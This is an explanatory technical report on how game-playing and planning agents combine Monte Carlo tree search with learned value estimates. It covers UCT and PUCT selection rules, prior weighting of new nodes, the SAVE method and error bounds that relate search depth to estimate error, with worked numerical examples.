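# Starting Tree Search from Learned Value Estimates in Self-Improving Agents

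## Value estimates, planning and tree search

In tree search, a program chooses an action by comparing possible futures. It builds a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are the actions it could take and the outcomes that could follow. There are usually too many futures to follow to the end, so at some point the program has to stop and estimate how good a situation is. In older chess programs, people wrote the rule for this estimate by hand. A self-improving agent learns the estimate from experience. It starts its search from the estimate, trains the estimate on what the search finds, and repeats, so that each search begins from a different and ideally better estimate.

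Programs have combined looking ahead with a separate method for judging positions since the earliest work on computer chess. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this split to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. Go was harder because programmers could not find a good way to score a position. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search avoided this problem by sampling whole games instead of scoring positions. A decade later, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one.

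### States, policies and values

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

A *state* s is a full description of the situation at one moment; in chess, the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* a is something the agent can do there. The action leads to a new state s′, with certainty in chess, and with some probability P(s′|s,a) where dice or weather come in. It also brings a *reward* R(s,a), a number that may be negative. In most board games the reward is zero until the game ends. The state has to contain everything that bears on what happens next, so that the agent can ignore how it got there. (Strictly, chess and Go break this condition, as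 Plaat points out, because their rules against repetition depend on earlier positions.)

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 0.35 of the weight of an immediate one. The usual choice for board games is γ = 1, which gives a reward the same weight however far away it is.

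The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts in s and follows policy π. The *action value*, Q^π(s,a), is the value of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Both depend on the policy, so the same chess position may be worth much more to a master than to a beginner, who will not find the moves that make it good.

Values at neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses how:

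V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of the states that step may lead to. If the next step brings no reward and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.2, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the current state is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An agent can therefore calculate values one step at a time, from the end of a game back to its beginning.

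Some policy does at least as well as every other policy in every state. Its values are written V* and Q*, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the available actions. An agent acts optimally if it always takes the action with the highest Q*, as *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (2021) explains, so an agent that knew Q* would not need to plan.

In any problem of interest, though, the agent does not have Q* and must use a *value estimate*, a learned predictor's approximation of the true value. In a small problem, the predictor can be a table with one entry per state. In a large one, it is typically a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states, so it has to generalise from the states it has encountered to those it has not, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

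For example, an agent might face a state with three actions in a game where a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives 0 and the discount factor γ is 1. The true value of each action is then the probability of winning after taking it, assuming the best play from there on.

| Action | True value | Learned estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
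| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The predictor's estimate is accurate for A, too high for B and much too low for C, which is the best of the three. Search is supposed to correct these errors. An agent that acted on the estimates alone would play B and win 40% of its games, instead of the 60% it would win by playing C.

### Why exhaustive planning is infeasible

An agent with a model of the environment, meaning the rules that give P and R, can in principle compute the true values. Value iteration does this by applying the Bellman equation to every state, with the best action in place of π(s), and repeating until the values converge to V*. Visiting every state becomes harder as problems grow. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) notes that the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. Twenty yes-or-no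 variables give more than a million states. Plaat cites estimates of 10^47 states for chess and 10^170 for Go.

Searching only from the current state excludes states the agent cannot reach soon, but the tree still grows exponentially with depth. With w actions at every node and d steps of lookahead, it has w^d branches. If every state offers three actions, as the root of the example does, five steps give 243 branches, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. If each action has two possible outcomes, the ten-step tree grows from 59,049 branches to about 60 million. Real games offer more actions, with roughly 35 moves per position in chess and 200 in Go, so looking four moves ahead produces about 1.5 million branches in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

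Pruning reduces the work of tree search, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, skips branches that cannot change the result. In the best case, it examines only about the square root of the full number of positions, so it can search twice as deep for the same work.

Sampling outcomes instead of listing them makes the amount of computation independent of the number of states, but that amount can still be very large. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, discuss an earlier method of this kind by Kearns and colleagues, which finds a nearly optimal action using a tree of fixed size, however many states there are. For three actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formulas for the tree's size give a depth of about 46 steps and 300 branches at each step, ignoring constants.

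The remaining option is to search some actions more than others. Kocsis and Szepesvári observe that searching only half the actions at each step would reduce the work of a D-step lookahead by a factor of 2^D, or about a million for twenty steps. To do this, the agent would need to know early which half to drop.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one node at a time, typically over a thousand to ten thousand rounds. It records the number of visits and their mean result for each action at each node. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method's applications outside games, divides a round into selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation (also called backup).

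Suppose the agent in the example has run 30 rounds without using its value estimate. It has visited A 12 times and won 6, B 3 times and won once, and C 15 times and won 9.

*Selection* starts at the root. A selection rule repeatedly picks an action, and the search moves to the resulting state, until it reaches a leaf, a node at the edge of the tree. Suppose the rule picks B at the root. *Expansion* then adds a new node below B for a state not yet in the tree.

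*Evaluation* assigns a number to the new node. In the original version, the program plays the game out from that node with random or nearly random moves and records the result as 1 or 0. The program can instead use a value estimate from a learned predictor, without playing the game out.

*Backup* passes the result back up the path to the root. At each node, the search adds one to the visit count and updates the running mean with the result. If the round ended in a loss, B now has one win in four visits, and its mean falls from 0.33 to 0.25. A win would have raised it to 0.5. A single result changes the mean more at a node with few visits, so the same loss at C would have lowered its mean only from 0.60 to 0.56.

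Averaging is less sensitive to noise than taking the value of the best child. When each child's mean rests on only a handful of games, the highest mean is often just the luckiest. Kocsis and Szepesvári ran uniform sampling on random game trees with both kinds of backup, and taking the best child gave more wrong moves than averaging, although it would have been correct in the limit. The value of a state under best play is the value of its best action, while the mean also includes visits to bad actions, but the mean moves towards the best action's value as selection concentrates on the better ones.

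When time runs out, the agent takes either the root action with the highest mean or the one with the most visits. Plaat prefers the most-visited action because a high mean may rest on very few rounds. The agent then faces a new state and searches again. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), which uses tree search to approximate a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, describes two ways to begin the next search. The agent can clear the tree, or it can keep the part below the action and outcome that occurred and delete the rest.

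The quality of the evaluation at the leaves can decide the outcome at the search budgets that agents actually have. Gelly and Silver (2008), in *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 × 9 Computer Go*, gave their program MoGo 3,000 simulated games per move against GNU Go, a conventional program. MoGo won 1.84% of its games with uniformly random playouts and 23.88% with playouts that followed hand-built Go knowledge. Veness and colleagues show that the choice of playout moves stops affecting the result in the limit, as the number of rounds increases and the tree comes to cover the whole horizon, but real searches stop long before that.

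### The UCT selection rule

The selection rule determines where the next round goes. The choice at each node is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Plaat gives the example of one machine that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 and another that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second machine pays twice as much per play on average, but there is a 90% chance that it pays nothing in the first 50 plays, so a gambler who relies only on results so far will probably abandon it.

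UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, is the rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced for this purpose. In state s it selects the action with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the mean result of action a in state s so far, which is the search's current estimate of the true action value. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken a from it. The mean term gives higher scores to actions that have done well. The square root term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as an action is visited and grows slowly while the search takes other actions. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, the search eventually returns to every action, however bad its results. An untried action has an infinite score, so the search tries each action once before comparing scores. The constant c sets the size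 of the bonus relative to the results, which lie between 0 and 1.

After the 30 rounds above, the scores at the root are as follows.

| Action | Visits | Mean result | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| C | 15 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.65 |

With c = 1, the next round goes to B, which has the worst record and the least evidence. If B loses that round and the one after it, its score drops to 1.03 and the search returns to C. With c = 0.1, the search would have stayed with C throughout, which is right in this case but wrong whenever the best action happens to start with a few losses.

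No single value of c works best for every search. A short search has too few rounds for much exploration, so it does better with a lower c. Plaat reports experiments on simplifying a large algebraic expression in which searches of 300 rounds did best with c near 0.4 and searches of 3,000 rounds did best with c between 0.7 and 1.2.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and a large enough bonus, the chance that UCT prefers a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the rounds increase. (The paper omits most of the proofs for lack of space.) The difficulty was that the payouts of the "slot machines" at a node change as the search below it improves. The bound on the chance of error may shrink very slowly. It falls as a power of the number of rounds, and the exponent contains the square of one thirty-sixth of the gap between the best action and the next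 best. In the example, the gap between C and A is 0.1, which makes that factor about eight millionths. UCT converged much faster in experiments than the bound guarantees. On random game trees, with a bonus adjusted for depth, the number of rounds it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of branches, much as for alpha-beta.

UCT became the usual choice, but Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that it is unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that plans each decision as it arises.

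None of this helps at a node the search has just added, because the node has no mean yet, and after two or three visits the mean is still mostly noise. Such nodes are common because, as Gelly and Silver point out, the tree widens so fast with depth that the search visits the vast majority of its nodes only a few times. They initialized each new node with a learned value estimate, treating it as though it came from a certain number of earlier visits.

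### What learning stores and planning computes afresh

Veness and colleagues use *planning* to mean searching into the future and *learning* to mean using past experience to make predictions. Their agent learns a model of the environment, while the agents in this report mainly learn value estimates.

Learning produces parameters that persist across decisions and games and apply to every state, including states the agent has never encountered. Gelly and Silver learned theirs before play began, from games the program played against itself, by shifting the estimate for each move towards the estimate for the next move. The result was a weighted sum of about a million yes-or-no features, each recording a small local pattern of stones, which takes very little computation to evaluate.

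Planning takes thousands of rounds to produce visit counts and mean values for the states below the current root. These statistics rest on evidence about those particular states, and the agent discards most of them after it moves. In the example, C's nine wins in fifteen visits are stored in the tree and are lost when it is discarded. The estimate of 0.2 for C is stored in the parameters, so until training changes it, the agent will get the same estimate the next time it meets C, and probably a similar one at states that resemble C.

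A self-improving agent combines search and learned value estimates in a loop. At each state, it runs a search using the current value estimate, takes the action the search selects, and records the state, the search results and, later, the outcome. Training then adjusts the parameters to bring the predictions for each recorded state closer to the search results or the game's outcome. The next searches use the new parameters. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, trained its network from scratch this way by playing games against itself. The agent improves when the search result for a state is more accurate than the initial estimate, which is plausible because the search examines later states and may reach real rewards. But the estimate also guides the search. The agent in the example can discover that C is worth 0.6 only by using search rounds on C, and its estimate of 0.2 favors using them on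 B.

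## Where the estimate enters the tree and how much weight it gets

How soon the search finds that C is worth 0.6 depends on where the estimate of 0.2 enters the tree. A program can use the estimate in place of a simulated game at each leaf, or as the starting mean of a new node, as though the search had already visited that node a number of times. It can also derive a policy from the estimates, or learn one separately, and use that policy to choose moves in simulated games or to guide the selection rule. Strong programs combine several of these methods.

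In the table, n₀ is the number of imaginary visits a new node starts with, n is the number of real visits it has had since, and N is the number of visits to its parent.

| Where learning enters | What it changes | Its influence as visits accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the leaf | The result of each round | Persists until the leaves reach states the predictor judges better, or the end of the game |
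| Policy in simulated games | The result of each round | Persists until the tree covers the moves that the policy used to choose |
| Starting mean of a new node | The node's mean | Fades as n₀/(n₀ + n) |
| Policy in the selection rule | Which action the search visits next | Fades roughly as 1/√N |

### Replacing the simulated game

Evaluating a leaf with the predictor is fast and avoids the randomness of a single simulated game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, compared AlphaGo's value network with simulated games on positions from human expert play. The network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 games played out by AlphaGo's fast simulation policy. A single evaluation was also nearly as accurate as games played out by AlphaGo's strongest policy network, and used one 15,000th of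 the computation.

AlphaGo nevertheless used both. It evaluated a leaf s as

V(s) = (1 − λ) v(s) + λz

where v(s) is the network's estimate, z is the result of one simulated game and λ sets the mixture. With λ = 0, which uses the network alone, AlphaGo was already stronger than every other Go program. With λ = 0.5 it won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two evaluations complement each other: the network approximates how a game between strong but slow players would end, while the simulation scores exactly a game between weak but fast ones. Later programs have dropped the simulation. MuZero, which searches inside a learned model of its environment, uses only the predicted value at a new node, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

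The drawback is that a node's mean is then an average of leaf estimates, and averaging removes noise but not bias. Suppose the predictor undervalues every position shortly after C by 0.4. Each visit to C returns about 0.2, so the mean stays near 0.2 even after a thousand visits. With unbiased simulations, AlphaGo's equal mixture would raise the mean to 0.4, which still ranks C below A. Further visits help only if they reach deeper positions that the predictor judges correctly or where the game is over.

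### Choosing the simulated moves

If the program keeps its simulated games, learning can make their moves more realistic. Gelly and Silver (2007) tried this in 9×9 Go in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*. They gave the program MoGo a value function that another program, RLGO, had learned offline, before the search began. They tested three techniques. One uses this value function to choose simulated moves, another uses it to initialize new nodes, and a third gathers extra statistics during the search.

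The simulation policy chose the move with the highest estimated value, with some randomness added because identical simulations would give the search no new information. As a player, the learned policy with little or no randomness outperformed both random play and MoGo's handcrafted policy by a margin of more than 90%.

The learned policy was a much worse simulator than the handcrafted policy. Gelly and Silver took 200 positions whose values people had labelled, played 1,000 games from each with each policy, and compared the average result with the label. The learned policies could beat random moves on this test but never came close to the handcrafted one. The pattern was the same in full games against GnuGo at level 0, with 5,000 simulations per move. UCT won 8.88% of its games with random simulations, 9.38% with the learned policy and 48.62% with the handcrafted policy. The difference between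 the first two is well within statistical error.

Gelly and Silver call this surprising. They suggest that every policy has its own bias, which shapes the distribution of simulated games, and that if this distribution leans towards an unlikely outcome, the average will be wrong however good most of the moves are. For example, a strong policy might always mishandle one particular defence in an even position. The attacker might then win 80 of 100 simulated games, and the search would record a value of 0.8. A weaker policy that blunders often, but equally often for both sides, would produce a value near 0.5. Gelly and Silver did not test this explanation directly, although they did check that the learned policies were still the stronger players when games started from the 200 test positions. Silver's later thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go* (2009), treats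 the strength and balance of a simulation policy as separate training objectives.

This use of learning is also slow, because the program has to evaluate the value function at every simulated move. MoGo ran 4,300 simulations per second with its handcrafted policy and 150 with the learned one. The match against GnuGo gave both policies the same number of simulations, so the learned policy would have done even worse with equal time per move. When the policy also chooses the agent's own simulated moves, it serves as a prediction of the agent's future behaviour, which creates convergence problems as well.

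### Starting a new node with imaginary visits

Gelly and Silver's other use of the value function is only to initialise new nodes. When the search adds action a in state s to the tree, it sets the node's mean to the estimate q₀ and its visit count to the prior weight n₀. After each new return R, the usual update adds one to the count and moves the mean towards R by their difference divided by the new count.

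After the first real visit, the mean is

q₀ + (R₁ − q₀)/(n₀ + 1) = (n₀q₀ + R₁)/(n₀ + 1)

The count times the mean is therefore n₀q₀ + R₁, and each later visit adds one more return to that product. After n real visits,

mean = (n₀q₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(n₀ + n)

If the returns average μ, the error remaining after n visits is the original error, q₀ − μ, multiplied by n₀/(n₀ + n). Half of the error remains after n₀ visits and a tenth after 9n₀. For games that end in a win or a loss, this weighting is equivalent to a beta prior, a standard way to state an initial belief about a probability. With n₀ = 50, B starts with 35 imaginary wins and 15 imaginary losses.

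In 9×9 Go the technique worked. With 3,000 simulations per move against GnuGo at level 8, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), the technique that draws its information from the search itself, first raised MoGo's win rate from 24% to 60%. RAVE scores a move by the average result of all simulations in which the player made that move at this point or at any later one, so it collects data quickly, though from situations that may differ. Initializing the RAVE scores with the offline value function then raised the win rate to 69%. The program needed only one evaluation for each new entry in the tree and still ran 3,600 simulations per second. The same value function that was hardly better than random moves inside the simulations was the best of four initial estimates that Gelly and Silver tried, including a handcrafted one. (By the time of Gelly and Silver's paper of 2008, improved versions of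 the handcrafted estimate had overtaken it.)

The best prior weight was 50. That number does not carry over directly to plain UCT, because Gelly and Silver applied it to RAVE scores, which accumulate data faster than ordinary visit counts. But n₀ should still equal the number of simulations that would give an estimate as accurate as the predictor's. In an even game, the average of 50 simulated results has a typical error of about 0.07. The predictor in the running example has errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.4, a typical error of about 0.29. The average of three simulations would have about the same error, so a weight of 50 would be far too high for that predictor.

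In the 2008 experiments, giving a poor estimate too much weight could make MoGo weaker than using no estimate. The clearest case was a rule that assumed a move had the same value as at the player's previous turn. Using a single weight for every node also treats reliable and unreliable estimates alike. In 2007, Gelly and Silver suggested varying the weight with the variance of the estimate.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) counts the predicted value as one visit, so it contributes about 0.2% of the mean in a node with 501 visits. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) instead applies a threshold to its RAVE-like statistics. A node uses those of its nearest well-visited ancestor until its own visit count is high enough, then switches to its own.

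### Overestimates and underestimates

Suppose the program enters all three estimates with n₀ = 50 and c = 0.5, and that real visits return the true values on average. At first the exploration bonuses are equal, so the search follows the means and gives about the first 50 rounds to B. As B's mean falls, A starts to receive visits too. After 100 visits, B's mean is

(50 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.4)/150 = 0.5

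This is level with A, and further visits lower it. By then A has had about 100 visits, so the search needs about 200 rounds to correct the overestimate.

C starts with a mean of 0.2, and until its first real visit its score is 0.2 + 0.5√(ln N/50). If we ignore A's bonus, the search first tries C when this score reaches A's mean of 0.5. That requires √(ln N/50) = 0.6, or ln N = 18, so the root needs about e^18, or 66 million, visits. (Including A's bonus raises this only to about 68 million.) If C loses its first game, which happens two times in five, its mean drops slightly and the search doesn't try it again until the root has about 150 million visits. C needs 150 real visits before its mean overtakes A's.

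At 3,000 simulations per move, the search would end without visiting C. The search would still help, since the agent would now play A and win half its games instead of playing B and winning 40%. But it would have produced no evidence that a better action existed.

The difference arises because the search visits an overestimated action often enough to correct its estimate, but rarely visits an underestimated one. The number of visits B needs is proportional to n₀, so halving the weight to 25 halves that number to 50. The wait for C grows exponentially with n₀. Ignoring A's bonus, it is exp(n₀ × (0.3/0.5)²) visits to the root, so a weight of 25 cuts it from 66 million to about 8,100. A's bonus matters more in so short a search and raises that figure to about 17,000. Putting too much weight on an overestimate therefore wastes some rounds, but doing so with an underestimate can rule out the best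 action for the whole search.

One precaution is to start untried actions with a high value. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* gives an unvisited move a direct win rate of 1, the highest possible. The search then makes at least some visits to actions that turn out to be bad. In a game with hundreds of moves, this wastes many visits, and the reason for using an estimate was to reduce that waste.

### Steering selection with a learned policy

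A learned policy can also direct the search without changing any node's mean. AlphaGo and its successors use a selection rule called PUCT, which picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P(s,a) is the probability the learned policy gives action a in state s, and the other terms mean the same as in UCT. With c = 1 and 100 visits to the node, an untried action gets a bonus of 6 if its probability is 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1 if its probability is 0.01. The bonus shrinks as the action receives visits.

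PUCT's bonus for a neglected action grows with √N, much faster than UCT's √(ln N). Suppose PUCT starts C with a mean of 0.2, as before, but with no imaginary visits, and the learned policy gives C a probability of 0.01. If c = 1 and we ignore the other actions' bonuses, C gets its first visit after 900 visits to the root, when its bonus of 0.01√N reaches 0.3. With a probability of 0.001, this takes 90,000 visits, and with a probability of zero, C never gets a bonus.

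The idea goes back to *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (Rosin, 2009), which studies a gambler choosing among slot machines. Before play begins, a predictor divides a total weight of 1 among the machines, and Rosin's rule penalizes those with low weight. Rosin proved that the rule's regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always playing the best machine, is at most 17√(n ln n)/M* over n plays, where M* is the predictor's weight on the best machine. The standard rule without a predictor has a worst-case bound that grows with √K for K machines. Ignoring constants, a predictor therefore improves the guarantee only if M* is greater than 1/√K. For 200 machines, roughly the number of moves in a Go position, M* must be more than about 7%.

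This guarantee does not cover PUCT. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that PUCT has become the standard rule although nobody has published a complete proof for it, and that its √N term probably came from experiment. Weichart derived alternatives that also account for the variance in an action's results, and these matched or outperformed their standard counterparts on a range of benchmarks.

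*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) provided a justification for PUCT after the fact. It showed that the shares of visits PUCT gives to actions approximately maximize the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the learned policy. The penalty's weight is c√N/(K + N), where N is the number of visits and K is the number of actions. With three actions and c = 1, the weight is about 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. The learned policy therefore dominates short searches and gradually gives way to the search's own values. PUCT also has a weakness in short searches, because some actions may get no visits, and a promising discovery needs many more visits before it shows in the visit counts.

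The best policy for guiding the search need not be the best player. AlphaGo's developers trained one policy network to imitate human experts and improved a second through self-play. The second beat the first in more than 80% of games, but the search worked better with the first. Silver and colleagues presume this is because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on the single move it rates best. The value network, however, gave better results when its estimates were based on the stronger policy's games.

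### How long a misleading tree can delay the search

The wait for C occurs at a single node. In a deep tree, the best path may look bad at every node along it, and the delays multiply. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs an example of this. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to AlphaGo's selection rule.

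The example is a chain of D decisions, each a choice between continuing and stopping. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/D with each further step, reaching 0 at the last decision. With D = 10, these rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. An agent that continues all D times receives 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, every reward it finds by continuing is lower than the reward for stopping at once.

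When the search finally takes the whole path, the bonus for continuing must have made up a gap of at least 1/D at every node. Under the AlphaGo rule, a node with m visits must therefore have a parent with at least (m/(cD))² visits, where c is the exploration constant times the policy's probability. That parent's parent needs roughly the square of that, and so on back to the root. Repeated squaring gives a total of at least 2^(2^k) rounds, where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down. For D = 20 and c = 2, k is 8 and the search needs at least 2^256 rounds, or about 10^77, while listing every path in a tree of that depth takes about a million steps. (The paper prints 2^2048 for D = 20, but its formula gives that value for D = 24.)

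UCT does even worse, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of the visits. With each step back towards the root, the number of visits required is the exponential of the previous number instead of its square, so the bound becomes a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D. Every round before the discovery loses at least 1/D, so regret is correspondingly large. This is consistent with Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT converges, which concerns the limit.

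Orseau and Munos built their chain to be as misleading as possible, and their proof uses no learned estimates. Both actions get a probability of 0.5, and Q is only the average of observed rewards. The proof also assumes that the search may revisit finished branches, so it does not apply to a program that marks them as done. A value estimate that gave early positions on the chain values near 1 would draw the search along it from the start. An estimate trained on games that usually stopped early might steer the search away from the chain, because the payoffs in those games fall with every step.

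### SAVE: learned action values with a weight of one

SAVE, introduced in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019), starts each action in the tree at its learned Q-value with a weight of n₀ = 1, as if the search had already tried each action once and received the predicted Q. At a leaf, SAVE uses the highest predicted Q among the available actions as the state's value. In the running example, with c = 0.5 and returns equal to the true values, this weight would give C its first visit on about the sixth round.

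SAVE also trains the predictor on the search's values for all the actions at the root, in addition to real experience. An agent that trains only on the actions it takes can keep an overestimate indefinitely. If the search shows that B is bad, the agent plays A and never gets the experience of B that would correct the predictor. Training on the search's values makes the correction to B last beyond the current move. However, an action that the search has not visited still has its old estimate as its search value, so this training does not correct an underestimate like C's.

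Hamrick and colleagues compared SAVE with a PUCT agent, which learned its policy from visit counts, on a task called Tightrope. The agent must cross a chain of 11 states, each with 100 actions, a large share of which end the attempt. With a small search budget, most visits go to these fatal actions, and a policy trained on visit counts can learn to prefer them. SAVE records their low values instead. It solved every version of the task that rewarded each step and most versions that rewarded only the final one, while the PUCT agent often failed when the budget was small and fatal actions were common. With larger budgets, both agents solved the task reliably.

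SAVE also did well in simulated construction tasks, where the agent stacks blocks and may choose from tens of thousands of actions. Trained with 10 simulations per decision, it far outperformed a UCT agent that used 1,000 simulations and a pretrained value function. In all of these experiments, the search used a perfect model of the environment.

Hamrick and colleagues then removed the training on search values and kept the rest of the method. The predictor became much less accurate, and search made up for this only when its budget was close to the one used in training. In two of the three construction tasks, larger budgets made results worse. The starting means are very unlikely to have caused this, since a weight of one becomes negligible after a few visits. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the decline to the leaves, where the search kept using the same poor estimates in every round.

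## How far to search for a given error in the estimate

A search can reduce the effect of poor leaf estimates by looking further ahead before it uses them. Suppose an agent has an exact model, searches every branch to depth d, and has a value estimate that is never off by more than ε. The agent's loss is the optimal value of a state minus the value the agent actually achieves from there. It is at most

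2γ^d ε/(1 − γ)

Each further step of search multiplies this limit by γ.

### Deriving the limit

The limit applies to an agent that replans at every step. In d-step lookahead, as *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, the agent finds the best plan for the next d steps, counting the rewards along the way and the estimated value of the final state. It takes only the first action of that plan, then plans again.

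A backup scores each action by its reward plus γ times the average estimate of the states that may follow, then takes the highest score as the state's new estimate. With an exact model, the only errors come from the estimates of the next states. Their average is off by at most ε, so each action's score is off by at most γε. The highest score is therefore also off by at most γε. After d − 1 backups, the error is at most γ^(d−1)ε.

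Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that d-step lookahead chooses the same action as one-step lookahead on values that have been backed up d − 1 times. This last step applies the discount once more, so the agent's score for each action is off by at most γ^d ε. In the worst case, the best action's score is too low by that amount and another action's score is too high by the same amount, so the agent may choose an action whose true value is up to 2γ^d ε below the best.

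The agent loses that much from one mistake if it acts optimally afterwards. But it may make a mistake that loses as much at every later step, for a discounted total loss of 2γ^d ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ^d ε/(1 − γ). The one-step version of this result comes from a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves it in full and notes that with γ = 0.99 the loss can be 198 times the predictor's error.

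The table uses γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 10. The last column gives the number of branches in a full tree with three actions per state and no chance events.

| Depth d | Largest loss from one decision | Largest total loss | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 243 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 59,049 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 4.8 million |
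| 20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 3.5 billion |

If the agent can tolerate a total loss of 0.5, it has to search to depth 14, because depth 13 still allows a loss of 0.51. In general, for a tolerated loss L, the depth must be at least

ln(2ε/((1 − γ)L)) / ln(1/γ)

Because the error ε appears inside a logarithm, a better predictor saves only a few steps, but these are the deepest steps, which add the most branches. Halving ε to 0.05 reduces the required depth from 14 to 7 and the tree from 4.8 million branches to 2,187. A higher discount factor requires deeper search. With γ = 0.99 and the original error and tolerance, the agent would need to look 368 steps ahead. Deeper search also reduces the number of training rounds the agent needs, according to *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but the work of each search grows exponentially with depth.

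The loss from one-step lookahead can come close to its limit. Suppose that in state X an agent can stay for a reward of 0.83, or move to state Y for a reward of 1 and then receive 1 at every later step. Both states have an optimal value of 10, but the predictor gives 10.1 for X and 9.9 for Y. One-step lookahead gives staying a score of 0.83 + 0.9 × 10.1 = 9.92 and moving a score of 1 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.91, so the agent stays at every step. Its discounted rewards total 8.3, which is a loss of 1.7 against a limit of 1.8. Two-step lookahead gives moving a score of 9.92 and staying a score of 9.76, so the agent moves and loses nothing, although the limit for two steps is still 1.62.

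The formula does not cover board games with γ = 1, where it would divide by zero. Without discounting, one-step lookahead can lose up to 2ε at each decision, so *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) limits the total loss to 2Nε over N decisions. For episodes of H steps and lookahead of h steps, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a limit of (2H/h)ε, where ε is the error introduced at each update of the estimate. This limit falls only in inverse proportion to the depth, so in an episode of 100 steps, ten-step lookahead reduces it from 200ε to 20ε.

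### Errors that matter and errors that do not

The ε in these formulas is the largest error over all states. An agent can't measure it without knowing V*, and training usually reduces an average error instead, which can be much smaller. Suppose a predictor is exact in 99% of states and off by 5 in the rest. Its average error is 0.05, but ε is 5. The one-step limit is then 90, even though no agent in this problem can lose more than 10.

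The limit can also be far too pessimistic, because large errors may occur in states the agent never considers or may affect all actions alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the formula describes the worst case and is not tight in general, and that later research derived tighter limits under certain smoothness conditions.

Adding a constant k to every estimate does not change the agent's decision, because the score of every d-step plan changes by the same amount, γ^d k, and the plans keep their order. A predictor that is too high by 3 everywhere and otherwise perfect has ε = 3 and a one-step limit of 54, yet the agent that uses it acts optimally. Efroni and colleagues use this fact in their analysis when they lower a whole value function by a constant to satisfy a condition that their proofs need.

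A constant error in the estimates can affect the agent's choice when some branches end before depth d. The search uses the actual result of a finished game instead of an estimate, so the error affects only the branches that are still open. The agent will therefore tend to prolong the game if the estimates are all too high and to end it if they are all too low.

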